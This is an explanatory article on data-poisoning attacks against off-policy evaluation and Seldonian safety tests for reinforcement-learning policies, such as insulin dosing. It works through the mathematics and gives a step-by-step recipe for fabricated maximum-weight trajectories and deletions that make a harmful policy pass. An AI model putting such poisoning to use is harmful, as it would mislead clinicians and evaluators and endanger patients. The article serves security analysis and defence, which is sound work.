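# Data poisoning of logged datasets used to evaluate policies

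## How is a policy evaluated from data that another policy produced?

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions that another rule made. Researchers in medicine, advertising and robotics use it to assess a new rule when trying the rule out might do harm. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering records to make an analysis of them wrong. An adversary who poisons the records used in an off-policy evaluation can make a harmful rule look like an improvement, and people who trust the estimate may then adopt the rule.

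Research on this subject began with two studies. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, worked out how much an attacker gains by adding invented records. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, studied small changes to real records. Both attacks exploit the way the evaluation is calculated, so this section explains that calculation first.

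### Decisions, records and returns

A person with type 1 diabetes makes too little insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, and has to inject some before each meal. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, the state is the patient's condition at the time of the decision, such as the current blood sugar and the size of the coming meal. The action is the dose. The reward is a number that drops as blood sugar moves away from the healthy range. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each possible action.

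One episode, from start to end, leaves behind a trajectory: the states, actions and rewards in order. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards,

g = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It is convenient to rescale returns so that they always lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the return it would earn on average.

Running the policy on patients and averaging the returns would estimate that value, but an insulin overdose causes hypoglycaemia, which is dangerously low blood sugar. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) ran a conventional learning algorithm on a detailed metabolic simulator. It often proposed treatments that made hypoglycaemia more frequent, even though its reward function penalised hypoglycaemia. They cite medical evidence that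 such an increase could triple a real patient's five-year mortality. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), on intensive-care treatment, and *DeepEN* (2025), on tube feeding in intensive care, treat experiments on real patients as infeasible and score their policies on past records.

The logged dataset consists of n trajectories produced by the behaviour policy, πb, which is whatever rule was in force when the data were collected. The task is to estimate the value of a new rule, the evaluation policy πe, from those trajectories.

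### Reweighting the past

The plain average of the logged returns estimates the value of πb, the policy that produced the data, rather than πe, the policy being evaluated. If πe chooses larger doses more often than πb, episodes with large doses are underrepresented in the records. Importance sampling corrects this mismatch by giving some trajectories more weight than others. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) explains how to apply this classical statistical technique to sequences of decisions.

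The correct weight follows from writing down how likely a trajectory H is under a policy π:

Pr(H | π) = d(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The factor d is the chance of the starting state, and each P is the chance that the patient's body moves to the next state after a given dose. (The chance of each reward belongs in the product too, and behaves like P.) Now divide the probability under πe by the probability under πb. The body reacts to a dose in the same way whichever policy prescribed it, so every d and every P appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Only the policies' own probabilities remain:

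w(H) = πe(a₀|s₀)/πb(a₀|s₀) × πe(a₁|s₁)/πb(a₁|s₁) × …

This product is the importance weight, and computing it doesn't require a model of human metabolism. Suppose that when a patient has high blood sugar, πb gives the large dose with probability 0.4 and the small dose with probability 0.6, while πe gives them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If the patient has high blood sugar at three meals and receives large, large and small doses, the weight is 2 × 2 × ⅓, or about 1.33.

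Multiplying by the weight works because πb produces H with probability Pr(H | πb), and Pr(H | πb) times w(H) is Pr(H | πe). The weighted returns in the old data therefore have the same expected value as unweighted returns under the new policy. This requires πb to give some probability to every action that πe might take. If πe uses a dose that πb never gave, no reweighting can recover what happens after that dose, and if returns are never negative, the estimate is too low on average.

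The probabilities are stored when πb is a computer program, but for a ward of doctors, an analyst has to estimate them by fitting a model of the doctors' behavior to the same records. Lobo and colleagues observe that an attacker could corrupt this step as well.

Two estimators use the weights directly. Writing wᵢ and gᵢ for the weight and return of trajectory i,

IS = (w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ) / n

WIS = (w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

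Ordinary importance sampling (IS) is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many datasets. A single estimate can still be far off, because one trajectory with a weight of 500 and a return of 1 adds 500/n to the result, and the total can exceed 1 even though no policy's value can. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) is a weighted average of observed returns, so it always stays between 0 and 1, but it is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and WIS equals that trajectory's return, which estimates the value of πb rather than that of the policy being evaluated. The bias shrinks as data accumulate, because the average weight approaches 1 and the two formulas converge.

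In practice, WIS is usually the better choice. Precup and colleagues explain intuitively that an unusually large weight has less effect in WIS because it enters the denominator as well as the numerator. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021) compared 33 methods on eight simulated environments and found WIS generally more accurate than IS for the same amount of data.

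### Estimators that use less weighting, or none

Both formulas multiply the whole return by the whole weight, so the reward after breakfast is multiplied by the ratio for the dose at dinner. That dose cannot affect the earlier reward, so its ratio only adds noise. Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to and including the decision that led to it. The estimate stays unbiased and usually varies less. A weighted version divides by the sum of the weights, as WIS does. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, the per-decision and ordinary methods give the same estimate.

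Direct methods fit a function Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following πe from then on. Under the Bellman equation, Q(s,a) should equal the immediate reward plus γ times the average Q at the next state, with the next action drawn from πe. Bellman residual minimisation picks the Q that minimises the squared gap between the two sides of this equation over the logged transitions. Averaging Q over starting states and πe's first actions then gives the estimated value of πe. This estimate has low variance because it involves no product of ratios. But if the true Q lies outside the family of functions the analyst chose, the estimate is biased by an amount that is hard to determine from the data.

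The doubly robust estimator combines the two. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended it from single decisions to sequences. It starts at the last step of each trajectory and works backwards:

estimate at t = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · (rₜ + γ · estimate at t+1 − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ))

Q̂ is a fitted value function, V̂ is its average over πe's actions, and ρₜ is the probability ratio for the single step t. The estimator uses Q̂ as a first guess and importance sampling to correct only its errors. If the ratios are correct, the estimate is unbiased even when Q̂ is poor, and a good Q̂ keeps both the corrections and the variance small. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the estimator reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

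Voloshin and colleagues found that none of these families was always best; the ranking depended on the length of the episodes, the randomness of the environment and the distance between the two policies. Researchers working with medical data often choose fitted value functions because a few large weights can dominate the estimate. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), one patient in 500 carried almost all the weight for one of the policies. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, had the same problem with 44,894 stroke patients from a Korean registry of 129,033, although each episode had only two decisions. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was about 0.2% of the nominal size, so Rhee used a direct method instead. It first showed a small but statistically significant gain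 over the physicians, but the gain was no longer significant after Rhee adjusted the reward for how ill the patients had been on arrival. Nobody had tampered with those records, so even a clean estimate can be misleading, and later figures for "damage" that treat it as the truth can be misleading too.

### From an estimate to a safety test

Suppose the estimate for πe is 0.55 and the value of πb is 0.5. The difference could be luck. Before replacing a treatment one would like a confidence lower bound, a number that the true value of πe exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the data are clean, where δ is a small risk chosen in advance, typically 0.05 or 0.01. The simplest recipe is the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality. For n independent quantities with the same expected value, each between 0 and b, it gives

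lower bound = mean − b · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For IS, the quantities are the weighted returns, and b is the largest possible weighted return. Since returns are at most 1, b equals i*, the largest importance weight that any trajectory can have for the given policies and episode length, whether or not such a trajectory appears in the data.

The bound can be useless when the largest possible weighted return is far above the returns observed. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested it on mountain car, a standard simulated control task, with 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps. The mean weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. As a result, the 95% lower bound was −5,831,000, for a quantity that cannot be negative. Their own inequality caps the weighted returns at a threshold,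 which they choose using a twentieth of the data. Capping can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound, and on the same trajectories it was 0.154.

What Thomas and colleagues call Seldonian algorithms use a lower bound to decide whether to accept a new policy. The designer of such an algorithm, rather than its user, should be responsible for keeping the probability of undesirable behaviour below a stated limit. In the version that Ozisik and Thomas analyse, the undesirable outcome is a policy worse than the current one, πb, so the algorithm must return a policy whose value is at least that of πb with probability at least 1 − δ. A safety test enforces this requirement by accepting πe only if the confidence lower bound on its value reaches the value of πb, which the analysis takes as known. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps πb.

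An algorithm that never changed the policy would always meet this standard, so it also matters how often a Seldonian algorithm finds a real improvement. In diabetes simulations by Thomas and colleagues, the algorithm improved on the initial treatment with three to six months of data, and in 200 trials it never returned a policy that made hypoglycaemia more common.

The guarantee also depends on which data the test uses. An algorithm that searches thousands of policies for one with a high estimate will find some that score well only by chance, and testing them on the same records would repeat the error. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) point out that with two candidates and a 5% risk of error on each, the chance of approving a bad one can reach 10%, and it grows with every further candidate. They therefore split the trajectories, using one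 fifth to choose a single candidate by any method and the other four fifths to test that candidate's safety once. If it fails, the algorithm reports "No Solution Found" instead of trying the runner-up.

They also tried replacing the strict inequality with Student's t-test or the bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much the mean varies. Both needed fewer trajectories, but they rely on approximations that hold only for large samples, so they don't strictly guarantee the promised error rate. In their mountain-car experiments, the actual rate still stayed below 0.6%, against an allowed 5%. In every version, δ accounts only for bad luck in sampling, not for records that πb never produced.

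### A worked example

A constructed example shows how these parts work together, and its numbers will also be used to measure the attacks. The test portion of the logged dataset holds n = 1,500 trajectories, and the remaining fifth of the dataset, 375 trajectories, was used to choose πe. Each trajectory has 10 steps, and δ is 0.05. The two policies differ most in the state with high blood sugar, where πe gives the large dose with probability 0.8 and πb with probability 0.4. The largest per-step ratio is therefore 2, and i* is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The true value of πe is 0.4 and that of πb is 0.5, so a sound test should reject πe. To exclude sampling noise, the example sets both estimators' results to exactly 0.4.

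The square root in the Hoeffding formula is √(ln 20 / 3,000), or 0.0316. The rest is multiplication by b.

| | IS | WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for πe | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest possible term, b | 1,024 | 1 |
| Margin subtracted | 32.36 | 0.03 |
| Lower bound | about −32 | about 0.37 |
| Value of πb to reach | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The whole difference comes from b. For IS, b must be large enough to cover a trajectory with weight 1,024, however improbable. Even a patient with high blood sugar at all ten meals would receive ten large doses from πb only about once in 9,500 episodes, so a clean dataset of 1,500 most likely contains no such trajectory. The margin is the same whether or not it does. For WIS, Ozisik and Thomas set b to 1, reasoning that dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the result between 0 and 1.

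An honest user with a good policy, say one with a value of 0.6, needs a margin of 0.1 or less to pass. This takes about 150 trajectories with WIS and about 157 million with IS. At n = 1,500, the IS test would reject even a policy with a perfect estimate of 1.

The WIS bound is less reliable than it looks, because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent quantities and dividing every weight by a common sum makes them dependent. A margin of 0.03 would be right for 1,500 independent and equally important records, but the real uncertainty is larger if a few trajectories hold most of the weight. Ozisik and Thomas acknowledge the lack of independence but include WIS because it works better in practice and people are more likely to use it. Sounder bounds exist. *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities* (2019) gives a lower bound for WIS that holds however large the weights are, and *Confident Off-Policy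 Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) develops confidence bounds for the same estimator when each episode is a single decision.

With clean data, both tests correctly reject πe. The WIS bound is 0.13 below the threshold, and the IS bound is about 32.5 below it.

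## What can the attacker change, and what does it want?

Those two rejections are reliable only if πb really produced all 1,500 trajectories. Someone with write access to the logged dataset can break that assumption in several ways, and the damage depends on which records the attacker can touch, which wrong verdict it is after and how much it may change. (It also depends on how much the attacker knows. Both core studies assume that it knows the data, the policies and the method of evaluation.)

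### Adding, replacing and altering records

The attacker that Ozisik and Thomas describe adds k fabricated trajectories to the n genuine ones, and the safety test then runs on all n + k. Each fabricated trajectory only has to be one that πb could have produced, with a return between 0 and 1. The analyst doesn't know exactly how patients respond to doses, and so has no model to check the trajectories against. A specialist might recognise some impossible trajectories, but genuine rare events can look fake too.

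An attacker could instead overwrite k genuine trajectories, which leaves the number of records unchanged. Ozisik and Thomas treat this as deleting k trajectories and then choosing which k to add. The second step is the insertion problem they solve. This reduction is correct, but they don't work out which trajectories to delete.

That choice can matter a great deal, as the worked example shows. With IS, a genuine trajectory counts only through its weighted return, so the attacker would delete the trajectories with the smallest weighted returns and gain very little. With WIS, a trajectory with a large weight and a low return lowers the whole estimate, so deleting it can gain the attacker much more. Suppose the 1,500 weights sum to 1,500 and the weighted returns sum to 600, which gives the estimate of 0.4. Suppose also that four patients did badly on the doses πe prefers, so that their trajectories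 each have a weight of 100 and a return of 0. If the attacker deletes those four, the WIS estimate rises to 600/1,100, or about 0.55, and the lower bound is about 0.51, so the bad policy passes even though every remaining record is genuine. The IS estimate rises only from 0.4 to 0.401. A guarantee against insertion therefore doesn't protect a WIS test against replacement, and a search for false records would miss the deletions.

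Lobo and colleagues' attacker can only edit fields of genuine records, such as a patient's recorded state or the reward, and each edit has to stay within a size limit so that the altered record doesn't stand out. In their experiments it alters only states, and the limit is a fraction of the typical distance between two states in the dataset. Because this attacker can't invent a patient who thrived on ten large doses, it has to find the existing records where a small change moves the estimate most.

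### Passing a bad policy or blocking a good one

A safety test can err by accepting a policy worse than πb or by rejecting a better one. Ozisik and Thomas study only the first error, because the second just leaves πb in place, which the Seldonian guarantee always allows.

Lobo and colleagues let the attacker push the estimate either up or down. They focus on the estimate itself, which stakeholders use both to approve and to reject policies, and their method needs only a change of sign to switch direction.

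Blocking a good policy also does harm, because patients stay on the worse treatment. The maker of a rival product might want this, and with WIS one false trajectory can be enough. Suppose πe is a good policy with a value of 0.6, and its estimate from the same 1,500 trajectories is also 0.6. Adding one trajectory with the maximum weight of 1,024 and a return of 0 lowers the WIS estimate to 900/2,524, or 0.36, and the policy fails the test. With IS, the same trajectory lowers the estimate only to 0.5996, because returns are never negative and so a false record can't reduce the sum.

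### How much the attacker may change

Ozisik and Thomas limit the attacker to a number of whole trajectories, k. Lobo and colleagues limit it to a share of the records, each of which is a single step, and also limit the size of each change. In the worked example, a 5% share of the 15,000 steps is 750 steps. An attacker who altered one step per trajectory could affect half of the 1,500 trajectories, and with WIS a change to one step can change the weight of the whole trajectory. So even when k is converted into a share, "5% of the data" can be a much larger budget in one study than in another.

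A limit can also apply to the total change across all records, leaving the attacker to decide how to spread it. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, capped the sum of the squared changes. Under their approximation, the attacker's best plan is to change each record in proportion to its temporal-difference error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation for that record. On a simulated walking robot, this did more damage than a fixed limit per record in 27 of 28 settings. However, a limit on the total allows a large change to a single record, which a limit per record is meant to prevent.

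### Spoiling the evaluation or spoiling the learning

Most research on poisoned logged datasets, including the work by Qiu and colleagues, studies attacks on the learning of a policy. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025), the attacker supplies or processes data that developers share, and it wants the learned policy to earn as little reward as possible. It erases rare patterns of behaviour from the dataset. Changing 1% of the data by about 5% cut performance by 90%.

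Researchers measure the damage from poisoned training data by how badly the learned policy performs in a clean environment. In an attack on evaluation, the policy πe is already fixed and the attacker can't change how it behaves, so the damage is the gap between its estimated and true values. An uncorrupted evaluation could catch a policy ruined by poisoned training data, but an attack on the evaluation removes that protection.

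An attacker with access to the whole dataset could poison the fifth used to choose the candidate, so that the search proposes a harmful policy, and then poison the other four fifths so that policy passes the test. A conference reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper found it odd that it left out attacks on the choice of πe. Ozisik and Thomas answer in the paper that such attacks make bad candidates more common but don't change the measure of security, which already assumes that πe is worse than πb. That seems right for judging a test, but it would not be enough for estimating how often patients come to harm.

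### Who could be in this position?

A data supplier, an intruder in a hospital database or an employee who enters records could poison a logged dataset deliberately. Ozisik and Thomas mention the breaches at Equifax, Yahoo and the Democratic National Committee, but those are known as thefts of data, and an attacker here needs to write data as well as read it. Ozisik and Thomas also consider accidents, comparing a few dozen false trajectories to a morning of data from a wrongly configured insulin pump, or to a spell of bad weather that disables a self-driving car's sensors.

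There seems to be no publicly documented case of someone falsifying decision records to sway an off-policy evaluation. The closest cases each have some of these elements.

In Connecticut, police record their traffic stops partly so that analysts can look for racial profiling. According to Insurance Journal's *Audit Finds Connecticut State Police Falsified Traffic Stop Data* (2023), four state troopers had invented hundreds of tickets to look more productive, and an audit then concluded with high confidence that at least 25,966 records in the profiling data were false. Daly and Allen (2024), in *Report of Independent Investigation of Connecticut State Police*, found that the force had known of falsified stops in 2018 and had not dealt with them effectively. But they also found that 74 of the 81 officers under suspicion had probably not engaged in intentional misconduct, according to CT Examiner's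 *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data* (2024). The invented tickets were insertions in the sense used here, although the troopers wanted better productivity figures.

A medical case from 2020 shows the position of a data supplier most clearly. A paper in *The Lancet* used about 96,000 patient records from the company Surgisphere to evaluate hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19, and it found no benefit and a higher risk of death. Live Science reported that the World Health Organization paused a trial of the drug after the paper came out and later resumed it. When outside reviewers asked for the full dataset, Surgisphere refused, citing agreements with its clients. Three of the four authors then withdrew the paper in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020),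 because they could no longer vouch for the data. The retraction doesn't establish that anyone fabricated records, but it does mean that the paper had judged a treatment using records that most of its authors could not check.

Logs can also be corrupted by accident. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe systems that choose which news story to show. Editors at MSN sometimes lock a story in place and override the algorithm, and a typical system then logs only the editors' choice. An analyst who mistakes this for the algorithm's choice will compute the wrong importance weight. They add that failures like these usually go unpublished, which may partly explain why documented cases are so hard to find.

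### Is the worst case too far from real errors?

Another reviewer objected that Ozisik and Thomas present their attack as a stand-in for real data problems without showing how much worse it is than those problems. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell whether a defence is worth the effort. Ozisik and Thomas argue in the paper that an algorithm robust to an adversary will also be robust to unplanned anomalies.

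There is some evidence that optimised attacks do much more damage than random changes. When Lobo and colleagues altered 5% of the records at random, within the same size limit as their attack, the value estimates barely changed. In one of Qiu and colleagues' settings, random noise lowered the walking robot's score from 3,718 to 3,152, while the optimised attack lowered it to 681.

But real errors can distort an estimate more than random noise does, even when nobody has chosen them for their effect. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, evaluated a treatment policy for dangerously low blood pressure on 6,863 recorded steps from 346 intensive-care patients. They looked for steps whose removal would change the estimate by more than 5% and found six. One had an influence of 29%. It showed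 a sudden, untreated drop in blood pressure in an otherwise stable patient, and an intensive-care doctor judged it to be either a measurement error or a brief episode of no importance. When they replaced the reading with the patient's last normal one, the step lost its high influence.

Robustness to an adversary also covers accidents, but only those within the limit set for the adversary. If no k inserted trajectories can raise the lower bound by more than a stated amount, then k trajectories that a broken pump produced can't either. But many accidents affect more than k trajectories. A badly calibrated sensor or a logging rule like the one at MSN can affect every record it touches, and a defender who allowed for ten false trajectories has no guarantee against a thousand.

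The guarantee also covers only errors that raise the bound. Suppose a glucose sensor sticks at a high reading and the pump's log repeats "large dose" at all ten meals. In the worked example, that trajectory has the maximum weight of 1,024, and its return is close to 0 because the recorded blood sugar was never healthy. This record is almost identical to the one that blocked the good policy above, but α-security, the measure Ozisik and Thomas propose, doesn't count a lowered bound as damage.

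The reply also leaves out a drawback of their defence, clipping, which replaces every importance weight above a cap with the cap. They acknowledge that a lower cap makes the algorithm more likely to keep πb. For example, suppose the good policy with a value of 0.6 is now evaluated with IS, and half of its estimate comes from genuine trajectories whose weights are twice the cap. Clipping halves their contribution, which lowers the estimate to 0.45. This is below πb's 0.5 even before the test subtracts a margin, so the policy fails on clean data.

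Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who can write to the records and what they stand to gain. If someone has both access and a motive, it makes sense to plan for the worst case, because an attacker will look for it. If the only concern is honest error, having a doctor check six of the 6,863 records is a much smaller burden and doesn't deprive patients of a better treatment.

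## Which trajectories would an optimal attacker insert?

Ozisik and Thomas proved that when an attacker adds k trajectories to make a bad policy pass, the worst case is k copies of a single trajectory. Anyone who knows the two policies and the episode length can construct that trajectory. But it looks very unusual, so an attack that moves the bound as far as possible may also be easy to notice.

### The attack as a choice of two numbers

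Ozisik and Thomas represent an attack as a function m that takes a clean dataset D of n trajectories and the number k, and returns D with k false trajectories appended. The function may depend on everything that goes into the safety test. The worst case is the m that raises the confidence lower bound the most.

The attacker has a huge set of possible trajectories to search, since each false trajectory in the worked example has ten states, ten doses and ten rewards. But IS and WIS use only two numbers from each trajectory, its importance weight w and its return g. If the k false trajectories are all copies of one another, the attacker only has to choose a w of at most i* and a g between 0 and 1.

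Write G for the sum of the genuine weighted returns and β for the sum of the genuine weights (600 and 1,500 in the worked example). After the attack, the lower bounds are

IS bound = (G + k·w·g) / (n + k) − i* · √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) )

WIS bound = (G + k·w·g) / (β + k·w) − √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) )

A bound is "adversarially monotonic" if it meets two conditions. First, for at least one permitted pair of w and g, adding the k copies must not lower the bound. Second, the bound must never fall as w rises with g held at 1, or as g rises with w held at i*, and it must have no local maximum that makes a smaller w or g better for the attacker. If both conditions hold, the attacker should make w and g as large as permitted.

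### Why the IS and WIS bounds are monotonic

For IS, the starting condition is easy to meet. If the attacker picks w and g so that their product equals the current average of 0.4, the average doesn't change. The larger dataset shrinks the margin, so the bound goes up slightly.

The margin depends on how many records there are and not on what they contain, so it drops out of both derivatives:

∂(IS bound)/∂w = k·g / (n + k)

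∂(IS bound)/∂g = k·w / (n + k)

Adding one unit of weight to each copy adds k·g to the sum, which the formula then divides by n + k. Adding one unit of return to each copy adds k·w to the same sum. Neither derivative can be negative, because weights and returns are never negative. When g is 1, the derivative with respect to weight is constant, so every unit of weight moves the bound by the same amount. In the worked example, each unit of weight on a single false trajectory adds 1/1,501, and all 1,024 units add 0.68.

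For WIS, the attacker can start with a trajectory whose weight is zero or nearly zero. Such a trajectory has almost no effect on the estimate, but it still counts as a record and narrows the margin. This is a flaw in its own right, because 1,500 such records would reduce the margin in the worked example from 0.032 to 0.022 without adding any information about πe.

The derivative with respect to the return is

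∂(WIS bound)/∂g = k·w / (β + k·w)

which is the share of the total weight that the copies hold. A single trajectory with weight 1,024 holds 1,024/2,524, or 41%, so raising its return from 0 to 1 raises the estimate by 0.41.

The derivative with respect to the weight is the more interesting one:

∂(WIS bound)/∂w = k · [ w₁(g − g₁) + … + wₙ(g − gₙ) ] / (β + k·w)²

The bracket equals β times the gap between g and the clean estimate. Adding weight to a false trajectory pulls the weighted average toward that trajectory's return, which helps this attacker only if the return is above the clean estimate. If it is below, extra weight lowers the bound, which is how one false record blocked a good policy in the earlier example. Ozisik and Thomas write that both bounds increase with the weight, but for WIS this is true only when the return is above the clean estimate. The definition therefore fixes g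 at 1, so every term in the bracket has the form w₁(1 − g₁) and can't be negative. The derivative is zero only if every genuine trajectory that carries weight already has a return of 1, in which case the attacker has nothing to gain.

Each unit of weight raises the bound by less than the one before because of the square in the denominator, but the attacker never gains by stopping early. In the worked example, the first unit on a single trajectory raises the bound by 0.0004 and the last by 0.00014.

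Neither bound has a local maximum elsewhere. The IS bound is flat in both w and g only where both are zero, and the WIS bound only where w is zero and g equals the clean estimate. Both are saddle points, from which the attacker can still increase the bound.

### The optimal trajectory

It follows that, for any adversarially monotonic bound, the best attack is to insert k copies of a trajectory H* with the largest possible weight (i*) and a return of 1.

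The formulas above assume that all k false trajectories are identical. The proof doesn't cover mixtures separately, but a short calculation shows that none does better than k copies of H*. With IS, each inserted trajectory adds its own w·g to the sum, and no product can exceed i*. With WIS, raising any inserted return to 1 increases the numerator and changes nothing else. Once all the returns are 1, the estimate is (G + W)/(β + W), where W is the total inserted weight. This rises with W, which is largest when every inserted trajectory has weight i*.

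To construct H*, the attacker uses the fact that an importance weight is a product of one ratio per step:

1. Search all pairs of a state and an action for the one with the largest ratio πe(a|s)/πb(a|s).
2. If that ratio is above 1, repeat the pair at every step of the episode. Otherwise, stop after one step, because each further factor below 1 would shrink the weight.
3. Fill in rewards that give a return of 1.

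The "otherwise" in step 2 hardly matters. In any state, the action probabilities add up to 1 under both policies, so the largest ratio exceeds 1 unless the two policies are identical, in which case πe isn't worse than πb and there is nothing to attack. In step 3, the formal definition of H* puts a reward of 1 at every step, which would usually add up to a return above 1 in a long episode, so the attacker has to scale the rewards down until they total 1.

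In the worked example, the pair is high blood sugar and the large dose, with a ratio of 2. H* is the record of a patient who has high blood sugar at ten meals in a row, receives the large dose every time and has a perfect outcome. Its weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Thomas and colleagues described the same trajectory in 2015 to find b for Hoeffding's inequality. They searched for the pair with the largest ratio and assumed that a trajectory could repeat it at every step and end with a return of 1. The IS margin is huge because it allows for this trajectory, which the attacker actually adds to the dataset.

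The weight grows exponentially with the length of the episode, while genuine examples become rarer even faster. For the policies in the worked example:

| Steps in the episode | Largest weight, i* | Chance that πb gives only large doses if blood sugar is always high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 2.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 in 98 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 in 91 million |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 1 in 870 billion |

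This can happen even when the two policies don't differ much. In the mountain-car data of Thomas and colleagues, a ratio of only about 3 per step pushed the largest possible weighted return above a billion.

If an episode has only one decision, the attacker can't repeat a decision within it. In Ozisik and Thomas's diabetes experiment, that one decision is the choice of values for two settings in the calculator that works out a patient's insulin dose before meals. The attacker looks for the pair of values with the largest probability ratio and records it k times, each with a return of 1.

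### Other estimators and other bounds

Ozisik and Thomas note that their analysis also covers per-decision importance sampling when the only reward comes at the end. When rewards can come earlier, the attacker should put the reward as late as the format of the records allows. Suppose there is no discounting and H* earns a return of 1 in ten equal parts. The first part is multiplied by 2, the second by 4 and the last by 1,024, for a total of about 205. If the whole reward comes at the last step, the total is 1,024.

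They also state that the analysis extends to Bernstein's inequality, citing Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. This needs a qualification. The Hoeffding margin ignores how spread out the data are, but the empirical Bernstein bound subtracts a margin that grows with the sample variance V. For N records between 0 and b it is

lower bound = mean − √( 2V·ln(2/δ) / N ) − 7b·ln(2/δ) / 3(N − 1)

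A few very large weighted returns raise both the mean and the variance. For k copies of a very large weight w among many genuine records, the mean rises by roughly k·w/N and the margin by roughly C·√k·w/N, where C is a constant that depends on the inequality. More weight helps the attacker only if k is larger than C². At δ = 0.05, C is about 2.72 for the Bernstein bound, so a very large weight lowers the bound if the attacker inserts seven copies or fewer.

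Student's t-test, which Thomas and colleagues offer as a less cautious way to run the safety test, has the same property with C at about 1.65. If the genuine weighted returns in the worked example have a standard deviation of 1, the t-test gives a lower bound of 0.36 on the clean data, and inserting one copy of H* *lowers* it to −0.04. The best single trajectory an attacker could insert has a weight of about 30, and it would raise the bound by less than 0.01. Thomas and colleagues observe that the occasional very large weighted return can make the t-test overly conservative on clean data too.

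Thomas and colleagues also tried Anderson's inequality on the mountain-car data. This bound is computed from the sorted weighted returns, and with 1,500 records and δ = 0.05, it doesn't depend on the size of roughly the top 3.5% of them. Raising the weights of the false trajectories above the largest genuine weight therefore has no effect on the bound until there are enough false trajectories to fill that top 3.5%.

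| Bound for IS (n = 1,500, δ = 0.05) | Number of copies from which more weight always raises the bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1 |
| Student's t-test | 3 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8 |
| Anderson | 54 |

So H* is the best trajectory to insert against the Hoeffding tests that the theorem covers. Against the other tests, it is best only if the attacker can insert enough copies. With fewer copies, a less extreme trajectory works better against a t-test or a Bernstein bound.

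### Could H* happen?

The construction does not account for how one state leads to the next. In the worked example, a patient who has just had a large dose may not have high blood sugar again at the next meal, let alone at the next nine. If the reward drops as blood sugar leaves the healthy range, ten high readings are also hard to reconcile with a perfect return. An analyst who recalculates the rewards from the recorded readings might catch the contradiction without any model of the body.

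Ozisik and Thomas's other test environment is a 3 × 3 grid in which an agent starts in one corner and earns its only reward by reaching the opposite one. This takes at least four moves, so with any discounting, no real trajectory has a return of exactly 1. A real trajectory also can't include a reward if the agent repeats the same move from the same square for the whole episode.

This makes the theory slightly inconsistent, because the definition of an attack function requires its output to be a dataset that πb could have produced, and H* may not be one. The theorem still gives an upper limit on what such an attacker can do, but the real limit may be much lower. Suppose a large dose always brings blood sugar back to normal by the next meal, and the two policies agree when blood sugar is normal. High blood sugar can then occur at no more than five of the ten meals, so the largest weight any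 real patient could have is 2⁵ = 32 instead of 1,024.

An attacker can design the records to be plausible. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) does this in an attack on learning. Its target is a world model, which learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each intermediate state appears twice in a stored trajectory, as the result of one step and as the start of the next, so the attack changes both entries together. It also looks for a false state that could follow from the previous step and lead to the genuine next state. H* trivially keeps the two entries consistent because its state never changes, but nothing in its construction makes that state reachable.

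### Would the defender notice?

One reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper suggested that a model of the environment might identify the false trajectories because they don't fit the rest. Ozisik and Thomas replied that the defender has no such model, and that genuine rare events can look false too.

The reply is reasonable for a single odd record but much weaker for several copies, because a defender who knows πb can check whether there are too many without knowing anything about the environment. However the patient responds, πb produces a weight of 1,024 at most about once in 9,500 episodes, so a clean dataset of 1,500 should contain at most 0.16 such trajectories on average. The chance of finding at least one is no more than about 15%, so a single one is hardly suspicious. The chance falls to about 1% for two or more and about 1 in 1,700 for three or more.

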